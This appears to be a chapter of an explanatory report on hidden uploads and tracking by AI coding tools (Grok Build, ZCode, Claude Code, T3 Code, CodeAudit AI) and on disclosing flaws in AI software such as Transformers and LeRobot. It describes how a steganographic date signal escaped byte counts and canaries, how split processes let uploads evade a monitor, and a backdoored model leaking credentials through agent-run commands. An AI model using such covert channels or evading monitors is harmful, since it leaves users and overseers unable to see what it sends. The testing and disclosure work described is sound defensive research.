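The model can't have received 5 GiB of files in 192 KB of requests, so the upload had nothing to do with answering the prompt. It also continued after the account had used up its free allowance and the model had stopped replying. cereblab ended the recording before the upload finished, so the test doesn't show that all 12 GB would have arrived.

A byte count doesn't show which files left the computer. To find out, cereblab planted a canary file containing a unique phrase in a real project and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening any files. The agent still uploaded a Git bundle, a single file containing a repository and its history. cereblab extracted the bundle from the recorded traffic, opened it as an ordinary repository and found the canary with its phrase intact. The same test on an unrelated project gave the same result. Together,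 the two kinds of test make a strong case because they show both the scale of the uploads and their contents.

cereblab had reached the opposite conclusion about the large uploads in an earlier draft. A monitoring tool had shown less than 1 MB leaving Grok Build's main process, which suggested that the uploads were failing. But a separate process handled them, and some went directly to Google's storage servers instead of through xAI's address. An investigator who watches only one process or one address can therefore miss most of the data.

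Grok Build had a setting called "Improve the model", which controlled whether xAI could use uploaded data for training. When cereblab turned it off and repeated the test on the real project, Grok Build still uploaded the repository, and the server's reply still listed uploads as enabled.

xAI's privacy policy mentioned the use of customers' data for training. cereblab found nothing about repository uploads in the installation and quick-start instructions, but did not search all of xAI's documentation.

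### What xAI changed

On 13 July the same version of Grok Build stopped uploading repositories. The Hacker News reports that cereblab repeated the test six times without seeing a storage upload, and that the server was now sending the program an instruction to leave uploads off. Another developer received the same instruction on his account. The program on cereblab's computer had not changed, so xAI had evidently changed a setting on its server. A later analysis found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99, so xAI could have turned uploads on again without users installing anything.

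xAI also pointed users to a command, `/privacy`, for controlling how long it kept their data. cereblab tested this command and found that it didn't reduce what Grok Build sent. Musk promised that xAI would delete everything uploaded so far. According to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, the company announced that it had stopped keeping users' data by default on 12 July, and said it had always respected the choice of users who disabled uploads. That claim is hard to reconcile with cereblab's test unless xAI meant some setting other than "Improve the model".

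By 15 July xAI had published Grok Build's source code, about 845,000 lines. Willison found remnants of the upload code, including a function that now only returned an error. xAI released the source code as a single commit (one recorded change), so outsiders couldn't see how the upload feature had developed.

There is better evidence for the repair than for the deletion of the uploaded code. Anyone can check the repair by repeating cereblab's test, but a network capture ends when the server confirms that it has received the data. It can't show whether xAI trained a model on the code, whether employees read it, how long xAI kept it or whether xAI has deleted it. cereblab explicitly makes no claim that xAI used the data for training.

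It is also unclear whether files outside Git's records were safe. The Hacker News says a file never committed to Git stayed out of the bundle, which follows from how bundles work. But cereblab did not test whether such files were uploaded another way, and Willison quotes a user who reported seeing Grok Build upload SSH keys and a password database from the home folder. Nobody has confirmed that report. Users who ran an affected version would still be wise to replace any password or key in the folders where they used it, including any deleted from the current code but still in the Git history.

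### ZCode: uploads that users could not open

Two months later, a developer found a similar feature in ZCode, a coding application from the Chinese company Z.ai, while looking for files to delete. ferstar (2026), in *Inside ZCode*, describes an encrypted 313 MB archive of a commercial project, with a note recording 564 failed attempts to upload it. ferstar took the program apart and reconstructed the process:

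1. ZCode asks Z.ai's server for permission to upload and receives a public key.
2. It packs the project into an archive and encrypts it with a new random key.
3. It encrypts the random key with the public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can recover it.
4. It sends the archive directly to Alibaba Cloud, which notifies Z.ai that the file has arrived.

Only Z.ai had the private key. A decrypting proxy could have revealed the upload and its size but not its contents, because the proxy removes only the connection's encryption, not the archive's. However, ZCode had left an unencrypted list of the archive's 42,411 files on the disk, so ferstar could still learn what the archive contained. Git's folder, which holds the project's history and cached copies of large files, made up 86.6% of the data.

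Huxiu's *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026) reports that ZCode filtered out files likely to contain keys but did not apply the filter to Git's folder. So a password that a developer had committed by mistake and deleted years ago could still have gone into the archive.

Stan (2026) reports in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* that an archive of about 15 KB, made from a public repository of 538 files, was uploaded from ferstar's computer. The 313 MB archive was not uploaded. A second developer, Feng Ruohang, checked the records of four projects on his own Mac and found a note in at least one that the server had accepted an upload.

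This evidence shows that the uploader worked, but not how many private projects reached Z.ai, and an archive on a user's disk is easy to mistake for proof of an upload. Chengming Technology claimed that ZCode had uploaded six of its projects, including passwords and employees' personal data. The Indian Express' *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue* reports that the company withdrew the claim three days later and said that it had "wrong evidence".

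ZCode's privacy policy covered files that users submitted "through conversation", a description that does not fit a background copy of the whole project. Turning off the two settings that appeared to offer control did not stop ZCode from packing and uploading projects. From the code, ferstar concluded that one setting governed only whether data was used for training and the other only whether the server indexed what it received. When ferstar deleted the archive waiting to be uploaded, ZCode made a new one within half an hour.

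### Z.ai's explanation and the checks on its servers

Z.ai apologised on 18 September, the day ferstar's post appeared. It attributed the uploads to a code-indexing feature that helped users return to earlier versions and generated a guide, called Repo Wiki, to each project. The company said it created the guide on its servers and destroyed the uploaded data immediately afterwards.

This explains only part of what ferstar found. Sending a prompt was one of the triggers for making an archive, even if nobody had asked for a guide. Huxiu also notes that, according to ZCode's documentation, Repo Wiki doesn't read a project's history, yet history made up most of the archive. ZCode's release notes of 16 September listed an improvement to the memory use of "repository snapshot uploads", so the engineers knew about the uploads and were still working on them. Z.ai later deleted that line.

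ferstar argues that a key only the server can use has one purpose, to let the server read the code whenever it wants. That goes too far as a claim about intent, because a server that generates a guide also has to read the code. But the arrangement does not suit the other purpose Z.ai gave. A user who wants to restore an earlier version needs a copy that her own computer can open. Huxiu considers a hasty product decision and careless engineering more likely than a plan to harvest code, partly because anyone collecting training data would have little use for hundreds of megabytes of cached files.

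On 21 September Z.ai released version 3.14.0 without Repo Wiki or the uploader, and published its source code. ferstar confirmed that the upload code was gone. As with Grok Build, the published repository doesn't include the program's earlier development history, so it can't show how the old uploader worked or when Z.ai added it.

Z.ai also commissioned two checks of its cloud storage. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body attached to the industry ministry, found no data in it. The security firm NSFOCUS reported that the storage area no longer existed. These checks are better evidence of deletion than xAI's promise was, but they can't show whether somebody copied the files first. Z.ai says it never used the files for training, which outsiders cannot verify.

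### A signal hidden in a date

A program can also send information without any extra traffic. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, Thereallo (2026) found an example in version 2.1.196 of Claude Code. Each session's instructions to the model contained a sentence giving the date, and the program could encode a message by varying that sentence's punctuation. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking text is called steganography.

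The signal depended on how the user connected. Claude Code normally contacts Anthropic directly, but a user can give it another server's address, for instance that of a company gateway or a reseller. In that case, the program changed two things:

- It wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens if the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi.
- It chose one of four similar apostrophes in "Today's", depending on whether the server's name was on a list of known domains, contained the name of a Chinese AI lab, did both or did neither.

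Two kinds of date and four kinds of apostrophe give eight combinations, or three bits of information. The change added at most a few bytes to a request and included nothing from the user's files, so neither a byte count nor a canary would have exposed it. Thereallo found it by reading the program's code, where the list of domains was also hidden with a simple encoding.

According to *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026), Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed on X that the company had introduced the signal in March as an "experiment". He said it was meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. He added that Anthropic had since developed stronger measures and had been intending to remove the signal.

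The domain list fits this explanation, since it contained many resellers and Chinese technology companies. But Anthropic had not told users about the signal, and Thereallo points out that the company could have used a documented telemetry field instead. A determined reseller could have avoided detection by changing the server's name and the time zone, so the signal was most likely to identify people who weren't trying to hide.

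In the code that Thereallo published, a user in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic sent the normal sentence, so Belanger's description of the signal as a tracker that monitored users in China is too broad. For users with a custom address, the signal could reach Anthropic only if the server at that address passed the request on. Alibaba nevertheless banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, citing "back-door risks". The signal did not let anyone run code on a user's computer, and Penligent warns against confusing it with separate flaws in Claude Code that did.

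Anthropic removed the signal within days of Thereallo's post. Belanger mentions no independent test of the new version. Penligent lists the full range of affected versions as unconfirmed, because Anthropic had not published an advisory specifying it.

### T3 Code: the same user on every computer

T3 Code is an open-source control panel that developers use to run agents such as Codex and Claude Code. In November 2026 a group of Chinese developers read its code and found that it recognised individual users. According to Xataka, T3 Code read the account files that Codex and Claude Code kept on the computer each time it started, and hashed the account identifier. It then attached the hash to its reports about which models the user ran, when and on which computer, and how many tokens they consumed.

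A hash doesn't reveal the account's name, but the same account produces the same hash on every computer, so T3 Code's makers could connect a person's activity at home and at work. When Pye tested software from JetBrains, a maker of code editors, it identified each installation by a less revealing code that changed when Pye reinstalled the program.

Pplware's *Open source não significa privacidade!* reproduces a statement that Theo Browne, who leads the project, published on 24 November. He said that without the hash, people with several devices had inflated the user count to more than three million. He also said that T3 Code had never uploaded files, prompts or answers, and that the hashes for Claude accounts had not worked properly. As evidence, he released all 95,789 reports that the program had sent about his own use, just over 100 MB of data.

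That is roughly one kilobyte per report, which fits a short record of activity better than the contents of a project. The data comes only from Browne, who chose what to publish, but anyone can compare it with the source code. Neither Xataka nor Pplware disputes his account of what T3 Code collected.

T3 Code had sent telemetry by default since March, yet in May its website displayed the claim "No telemetry". A redesign in June removed the claim. Users could turn telemetry off throughout, but only if they knew which environment variable to set.

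Version 0.1.12, released on 25 November, no longer reads the account files and identifies each installation by a random number instead. Outsiders can verify this change because the code is public, which they could not do with xAI's or Z.ai's deletions. Telemetry is still on by default. The program's settings have no switch for it, so users who want to turn it off have to set `T3CODE_TELEMETRY_ENABLED=false` before starting T3 Code.

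### Documented statistics and covert collection

Telemetry that a maker documents and lets users turn off is common in programming tools. Where possible, Pye recorded each agent with telemetry off, then on, and then with its telemetry addresses blocked. Codex CLI went through only one run, because Pye found no telemetry setting to change. The table shows four of the seven agents as they were in 2025:

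| Agent | Telemetry by default | Amount in one test with telemetry on | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junie, in the PyCharm editor | The user had to choose | 6 requests | The choice at first start |
| Gemini CLI | On with a free key | 8 requests | A line in a settings file |
| Claude Code | On | Almost 1,000 requests, 2.4 MB | Two environment variables |
| Codex CLI | None found | No separate requests in its only run | No setting found |

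The number of requests is a poor measure of privacy, because Junie and Gemini CLI packed many events into each one, while Claude Code sent most events separately. The reports Pye describes contained identifiers, times and the names of the tools an agent had used. The agents' normal requests to the model revealed more, since they included code and the whole conversation so far. Pye notes that a capture can't show what a company does with that code after receiving it.

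Some programs for running models locally also collect usage data by default, as their documentation explains. In 2025 vLLM sent anonymous statistics about hardware and models unless the user set `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1`. Hugging Face's libraries also collected some usage data unless the user set `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1`. Ollama's developers said they did not see prompts or answers when a model ran locally, though the program still contacted the internet for updates and models. Any release can change these defaults, so users should check the documentation for their version.

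Telemetry can be hard to find even when it is documented. TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'* describes a Claude Code plugin from the hosting company Vercel that collected telemetry from every project, although it could recognise whether a project used Vercel's services. Users could opt out, but the instructions were in the plugin's own folder and did not appear during installation.

CodeAudit AI, an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, went much further. Its makers advertise it as an AI code reviewer. Zargarov, a researcher at the security company Akamai, found in October 2026 that it recorded every edit, even if the user never asked for a review. If she pasted more than about 50 characters, it sent the text to a remote server with the file's name and location. It also kept a log on her computer of the code she typed, pasted and deleted.

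The extension asked for consent before an ordinary review but not before sending pasted text. It had no published description of what it collected, and the GitHub page it referred to was unavailable. It also sent everything without encryption, so anyone on the same network might have been able to read a pasted password. Zargarov acknowledges that some of this collection could support real features, such as looking for similar code. But users could not have learned from the extension's description that it would send pasted text to a stranger.

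### Weights cannot open a connection

Weights stored as plain data, such as safetensors files, can't contact a server, because that requires a system call, which only running code can make. A backdoor in the weights can change what the model writes, but if the surrounding program just displays the text, nothing leaves the computer.

A model can leak data when a program acts on the text it writes. An agent may run a command the model wrote, which is how ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model sent out credentials. Even a chat window can leak data if it automatically loads images, because the model can write an image address that contains part of the conversation.

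Pye asked Codex, Junie and Gemini CLI to show the user's Amazon cloud credentials. Codex read the credentials file without asking for confirmation, Junie required approval for at least one command, and Gemini CLI refused to read outside the project folder. When asked to upload a test report to a public file-sharing site, all three did so after the user approved. After an agent reads a file, the contents normally go into its next request to the model, so a hosted model's provider receives them too.

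A user with a local model can test the whole system by disconnecting the computer from the internet. The weights will work as before, and any feature that stops working must have relied on a connection.

### Blocking traffic, reading code or trusting a switch

Users can prevent unwanted uploads by blocking outgoing connections, by reading the source code before they install a program, or by relying on its settings. The five cases show how differently these measures perform:

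| Case | Blocking the destination | Reading the code | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | Difficult, because most recorded uploads shared an address with the model | Possible only after xAI published it | "Improve the model" had no effect, but a line in a configuration file worked |
| ZCode | Possible, because archives went to a separate storage address | Revealed the uploader | Neither switch worked |
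| Claude Code | Not possible without blocking the prompt itself | Revealed the signal | Inactive without a custom server address |
| T3 Code | Probably possible, because the agents contact their models separately | Revealed the hash | An environment variable worked |
| CodeAudit AI | Possible, but the AI review would stop too | Revealed the collection | The consent check did not cover pasted text |

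Blocking is the strongest of the three because it doesn't depend on the maker's honesty or on anyone having found the problem. It works best if the user blocks everything and then permits only the addresses a program needs. PyCharm and Gemini CLI both kept working when Pye blocked their telemetry, though Gemini CLI made over a hundred more attempts to send it.

An ordinary firewall can distinguish traffic only by address. Grok Build sent prompts and most of the recorded repository data to the same address, so a firewall would have had to allow both or block both. A company can separate them with a decrypting proxy that inspects each request. However, the proxy handles all employees' traffic in readable form, and it would not have detected an unusual apostrophe.

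Reading the code can reveal behaviour that a test never triggers, such as Claude Code's signal. But it takes time and skill, and publishing the code doesn't mean that anyone will read it. T3 Code's telemetry had been on by default for about eight months before outsiders drew attention to it. The published code may also differ from the program people install. According to Xataka, Microsoft adds telemetry to Visual Studio Code that is missing from the source code on GitHub. And when a server controls whether data is collected, as with Grok Build and ZCode, the code shows only what the program can send.

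A settings switch is easy to use, but its effect can be misunderstood. A developer called wetlink tested Grok Build's local settings and posted the results under cereblab's analysis. wetlink first reported that Grok Build ignored two of the settings, then found that environment variables on the test computer had been overriding the configuration file. Grok Build followed environment variables first, the configuration file second and the server's instructions last. One line in the configuration file, `disable_codebase_upload = true`, stopped the repository uploads even when wetlink tried to force them on.

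That setting was safer than xAI's server-side shut-off, because xAI could reverse the shut-off at any time. But Grok Build updates automatically, and a new version might handle the setting differently, so wetlink published a script for repeating the canary test after every update.

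## Vulnerability records: how flaws are reported, fixed and missed

Publishing a way to take over other people's computers also informs attackers, so security researchers usually tell the program's developers first and give them time to fix the flaw. Outsiders can use the resulting dated reports, release notes and CVE entries to work out how long users were at risk.

### How coordinated disclosure works

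Telling the developers before the public is called coordinated disclosure. It normally has five steps:

1. The researcher sends the developers a private report that explains how to reproduce the flaw.
2. The developers confirm the flaw and judge how serious it is.
3. An organisation authorised by the CVE programme reserves a number for it. This can be the software's maker, a security company or a bounty platform, which collects reports and pays for good ones.
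4. The developers release a new version with a fix.
5. The organisation that reserved the number publishes the CVE entry, and the developers publish an advisory that tells users to upgrade. The researcher may then publish the details.

Many researchers set a deadline so that developers can't postpone a fix forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the deadline passes without a fix, the researcher may publish the flaw, which lets users protect themselves in other ways.

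Open-source projects need to publish a fix and its advisory at nearly the same time. Attackers can study the changed code as soon as it is public, while most users wait for someone to tell them to upgrade.

### Transformers: a quick fix and a late warning

On 23 February 2026, Pluto Security reported the flaw that let a configuration file run code in Transformers through huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. An automated system at huntr closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024 and lowered the researcher's credibility rating. Pluto Security then sent Hugging Face a private advisory through GitHub.

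Hugging Face then acted quickly. A maintainer proposed a fix on 2 March, and version 5.3.0 came out on 4 March, nine days after the first report. But the proposal was public and titled "Fix kernels security issue", so an attacker following the project had two days to study the flaw before users could install the new version.

The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" among routine fixes, with no severity rating and no warning that loading a model could run a stranger's code. The CVE entry appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix, and Pluto Security's full account followed on 4 June.

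MITRE's entry shows that huntr reserved the number on 18 March, so it went unpublished for 67 days. Developers sometimes delay an announcement to give users time to upgrade before attackers learn the details. Here the delay did little to protect users, because the repaired code was already public and few users knew they had an urgent reason to upgrade.

Downloads of repaired versions overtook those of vulnerable ones on 5 April. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads, or seven to eight million. Pluto Security blames the inconspicuous release notes, which is plausible, but the difficulty of upgrading was probably also a cause. The CVE entry lists no repaired release in the version 4 series, so users of version 4.57 had to move to version 5 to get the fix, and a new major version often breaks existing programs. Pluto Security's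 figures end at about the time the CVE entry appeared, so they can't show whether a clear warning would have led users to upgrade sooner.

### LeRobot: public before a fix

LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source software for controlling robots. The model can run on a separate server, which receives camera images and other data from the robot and sends back instructions for its movements. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the server and the robot both used pickle to read each other's messages, and that the connection had no login or encryption. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could therefore run commands on it without persuading a user to load a malicious model.

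A researcher known as chenpinji reported the flaw in December 2025. LeRobot's developers acknowledged it in January and said they would have to rewrite almost all of that part of the code. Steven Palma, who leads the project's technical work, said security in real deployments had not been a strong focus because LeRobot had mainly been a tool for research and prototypes.

Valentin Lobstein, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found the same flaw independently. GCVE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), an entry in a European vulnerability database, dates its publication to 27 February. In late April, the developers had still not released a fix and planned to include one in version 0.6.0.

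| Step | Transformers (CVE-2026-4372) | LeRobot (CVE-2026-25874) |
|---|---|---|
| First known report | 23 February 2026 | December 2025 |
| CVE number reserved | 18 March | 6 February |
| Flaw public | 24 May, though the fix was visible from 2 March | 27 February |
| CVE entry published | 24 May | 23 April |
| Repaired release | 4 March | None named as of 30 September |

Version 0.6.0 came out on 7 July, 130 days after the flaw became public. Hugging Face's announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), mentions "hundreds of bug fixes" but not this flaw. It also tells users who need an older Nvidia robot model to pin version 0.5.1, without warning that this version is vulnerable.

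The CVE entry lists versions through 0.5.1 as affected. The change history in NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, shows that VulnCheck added this limit on 23 April, more than two months before 0.6.0 was released. VulnCheck kept the limit when it updated the entry a week after the release, which is consistent with 0.6.0 fixing the flaw but doesn't confirm it. Anyone who runs the server should check whether its code still uses pickle on incoming data, and block access from untrusted networks either way.

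Publishing the flaw before a fix was available was risky but, on balance, justified. On 24 April the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that a demonstration of the attack was public and that attackers could automate it, but it recorded no actual attacks. An automated forecast attached to GCVE's entry on 30 September put the chance of exploitation within the next 30 days at about 1%. The developers had known about the flaw since at least January, and users could protect themselves by restricting access to the server.

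GitHub had not reviewed its advisory on LeRobot when it appeared on 23 April, according to GCVE's *GHSA-f7vj-73pm-m822* (2026). GitHub's Dependabot sends automatic alerts only for reviewed advisories, so developers whose projects depended on LeRobot would not have received one that day.

### When developers call it documented behaviour

Developers may also reply that a reported flaw is not a flaw. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues this about Keras's safe mode, arguing that models are code. On that view, anyone who loads a model from a stranger has chosen to run that person's code.

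There is a good case for this view. Python's documentation warns against loading untrusted pickle files. If every program that loads such a file counted as vulnerable, the CVE catalogue would fill with entries that developers could resolve only by abandoning the format. Users might also think a fully updated loader is safe, when they should be isolating unfamiliar models.

The researchers' case is that developers who call a setting "safe mode" are promising protection to users who turn it on. If the setting does nothing for some files, a general warning elsewhere in the documentation is a poor substitute for fixing it. Keras's developers agreed with the researchers.

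Google's argument is sound for unrestricted pickle, but weak for a setting that claims to restrict what a file can do. It also doesn't excuse LeRobot, because people running its server hadn't chosen to load a stranger's file. The server accepted data from anyone who could connect. Lobstein found comments in LeRobot's code that suppressed a security checker's warnings about pickle, so the developers had evidently seen one.

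### What CVE entries cover poorly

A CVE entry works best for a mistake in a named product that the developers can fix in a new version. Several dangers to AI models are not of this kind.

Backdoored weights contain no programming mistake, and there may be no repaired version to install. A vulnerability record can still name a compromised release of a legitimate product. In 2024, for example, CVE-2024-3094 identified two versions of the compression program XZ Utils in which an attacker had hidden a backdoor. But many model repositories have no version numbers. Volunteers also publish quantized or fine-tuned copies under other names and with different hashes, and a record for the original model would not automatically lead users to those copies.

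A hub usually responds to a malicious repository by removing it. This stops new downloads from that page, but it doesn't warn people who already have the files or remove copies elsewhere. For example, one of the malicious GGUF files that Düzgün found stayed available from Ollama. For software packages, the Open Source Security Foundation keeps a public list of malicious releases from registries such as PyPI and npm. A similar list of malicious model files and their hashes would let other hubs and users search for exact copies, but it would miss altered ones.

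With a hosted service, the operator can introduce or remove a flaw without changing anything on the customer's computer. One version of Grok Build uploaded whole repositories until xAI changed a setting on its server. A vulnerability record that listed this version as affected would have become misleading after that change. In 2024 Microsoft began publishing CVE entries for serious flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. But outsiders often can't see flaws in hosted services, so the record depends on the operator's willingness to report them.

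### A proposal for reporting flaws in AI models

Some failures fall outside the CVE system because they aren't security flaws in the usual sense. A model might reveal personal information from its training data, or give dangerous instructions when a user phrases a request in a certain way. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-part system for reporting such flaws in general-purpose AI.

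The first is a standard report that identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and explains which policy the behaviour violates. Researchers would also follow common rules, such as avoiding harm to other users.

The second is a disclosure programme at each company that accepts reports of more than conventional security flaws. The company would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they follow the rules. Researchers need this protection because many companies' terms of use forbid provoking harmful answers or getting around safeguards, which testers have to do. A researcher who fears losing access may keep a discovery private or publish it anonymously without telling the company.

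The third is a central body that passes reports to everyone affected. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, and a flaw in an open model can persist in products built on it. At present, a researcher may have to find and contact each company separately.

The proposal has drawbacks. A broader definition of a flaw leads to more reports, many of them trivial or duplicates, and the misclassified Transformers report shows how automated sorting can reject a serious one. Legal protection also needs clear limits, since an attacker can claim to be a researcher. These are good reasons to define the rules carefully, but they don't justify leaving honest testers to guess whether a company will take action against them.

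Companies have adopted only parts of the proposal. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both offered rewards of up to $25,000 for general methods of getting around their models' safeguards against biological or other dangerous weapons. But both companies restricted who could take part, and OpenAI required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement can prevent misuse of a discovery, but it also keeps the makers of similar models from learning about it.

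In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute supported extending disclosure programmes to safeguards. The CVE programme handles AI software through its existing system, in which specialised organisations such as huntr can assign CVE numbers. Each entry must concern a security weakness in an identifiable product, which excludes many of the flaws that Longpre and colleagues describe.

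### What the EU now requires

The steps described so far are largely voluntary. The first reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026. They apply to manufacturers that sell or otherwise commercially supply software or connected devices in the EU, wherever they are based, and cover products already on the market.

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A severe incident could be, for example, an attack on the manufacturer that puts malicious code into its product. Manufacturers report both through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

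| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The compromise of LiteLLM would probably have qualified as a severe incident if the law had applied in March and covered LiteLLM's maker. If the maker had learned of it at noon on 24 March, it would have had to send an early warning by noon on 25 March and a fuller notification by noon on 27 March. The law also requires manufacturers to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

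Under the law, reporting duties for open-source software depend on each party's role. Volunteers who publish software non-commercially have none. A company that includes their code in a commercial product must report exploited flaws in that product, even if the flaw is in the volunteers' code. Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties. They must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for that development. They can't be fined for failing to report.

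It is less clear how the Act treats a free library such as Transformers, which a company publishes alongside paid services. That depends partly on whether the company makes money from the library. It is also unclear how the Act treats weights published by themselves, because it defines software as computer code.

Even if the duties covered Transformers and LeRobot, neither flaw would have triggered a report on the available evidence, because CISA recorded no attacks using them and a researcher's demonstration is not enough. The part of the Act that takes effect on 11 December 2027 is more relevant to the 81-day gap at Transformers, because it will require manufacturers to publish information about a vulnerability, including its severity and the affected products, once they have released the fix. They may delay only for a justified security reason.

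Early reports are also risky because they can describe unfixed flaws. In 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a government collection of such flaws would attract spies and criminals. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but let the authorities limit the sharing of sensitive details in exceptional cases.

The reports are not public, so outsiders can't yet use them to count attacks on AI software. ENISA must analyse trends in them every two years, and the first analysis is due by September 2028.

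### Why a low count proves little

Vulnerability records are good evidence of how developers respond to a reported flaw. Transformers had a repaired release after nine days, while LeRobot's next release candidate came out more than six months after the first report. Hugging Face maintains both, so knowing which company maintains a program is a poor guide to how quickly it will be repaired.

The severity scores are less informative than they look. Pluto Security rated the Transformers flaw 9.6 out of 10, but Hugging Face lowered the score to 7.8. The scores describe how an attack works and what it could do, not how many people use the program. An attacker might be able to control a robot through the LeRobot flaw, which has a score of 9.3, but VulnCheck left the optional field for physical safety blank.

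Lists of affected versions can also be wrong. The OSV database automatically converted MITRE's entry for Transformers into a version list, using labels in the project's code history. The list includes version 2.0.0, released years before the vulnerable code existed, but omits the widely used 4.57 releases that Pluto Security identified as vulnerable. A tool that relied only on this list would raise a false alarm for 2.0.0 and miss the 4.57 releases.

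The number of entries is the least reliable measure because it depends on how many people have looked for flaws. The Transformers flaw existed for 268 days before its CVE entry appeared, and LeRobot's flaw had no entry until four months after the first report.

A single investigation can greatly change the number of recorded flaws. Digregorio and colleagues added six entries for Keras and Skops alone. The absence of similar entries for a format they did not search, such as XGBoost's JSON, is little evidence of its safety. In Transformers, a second entry for bypassing `trust_remote_code` came ten days after the first, according to GCVE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026). Both flaws were already present in version 5.2.0, so the code had not become worse between the two entries.

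Someone choosing between two libraries can learn more by checking who has examined the code, whether the developers accept private reports and how soon they fix reported flaws than by counting recorded flaws. A library with several flaws that were fixed promptly may well be safer than a library that nobody outside the project has tested and that has no recorded flaws.
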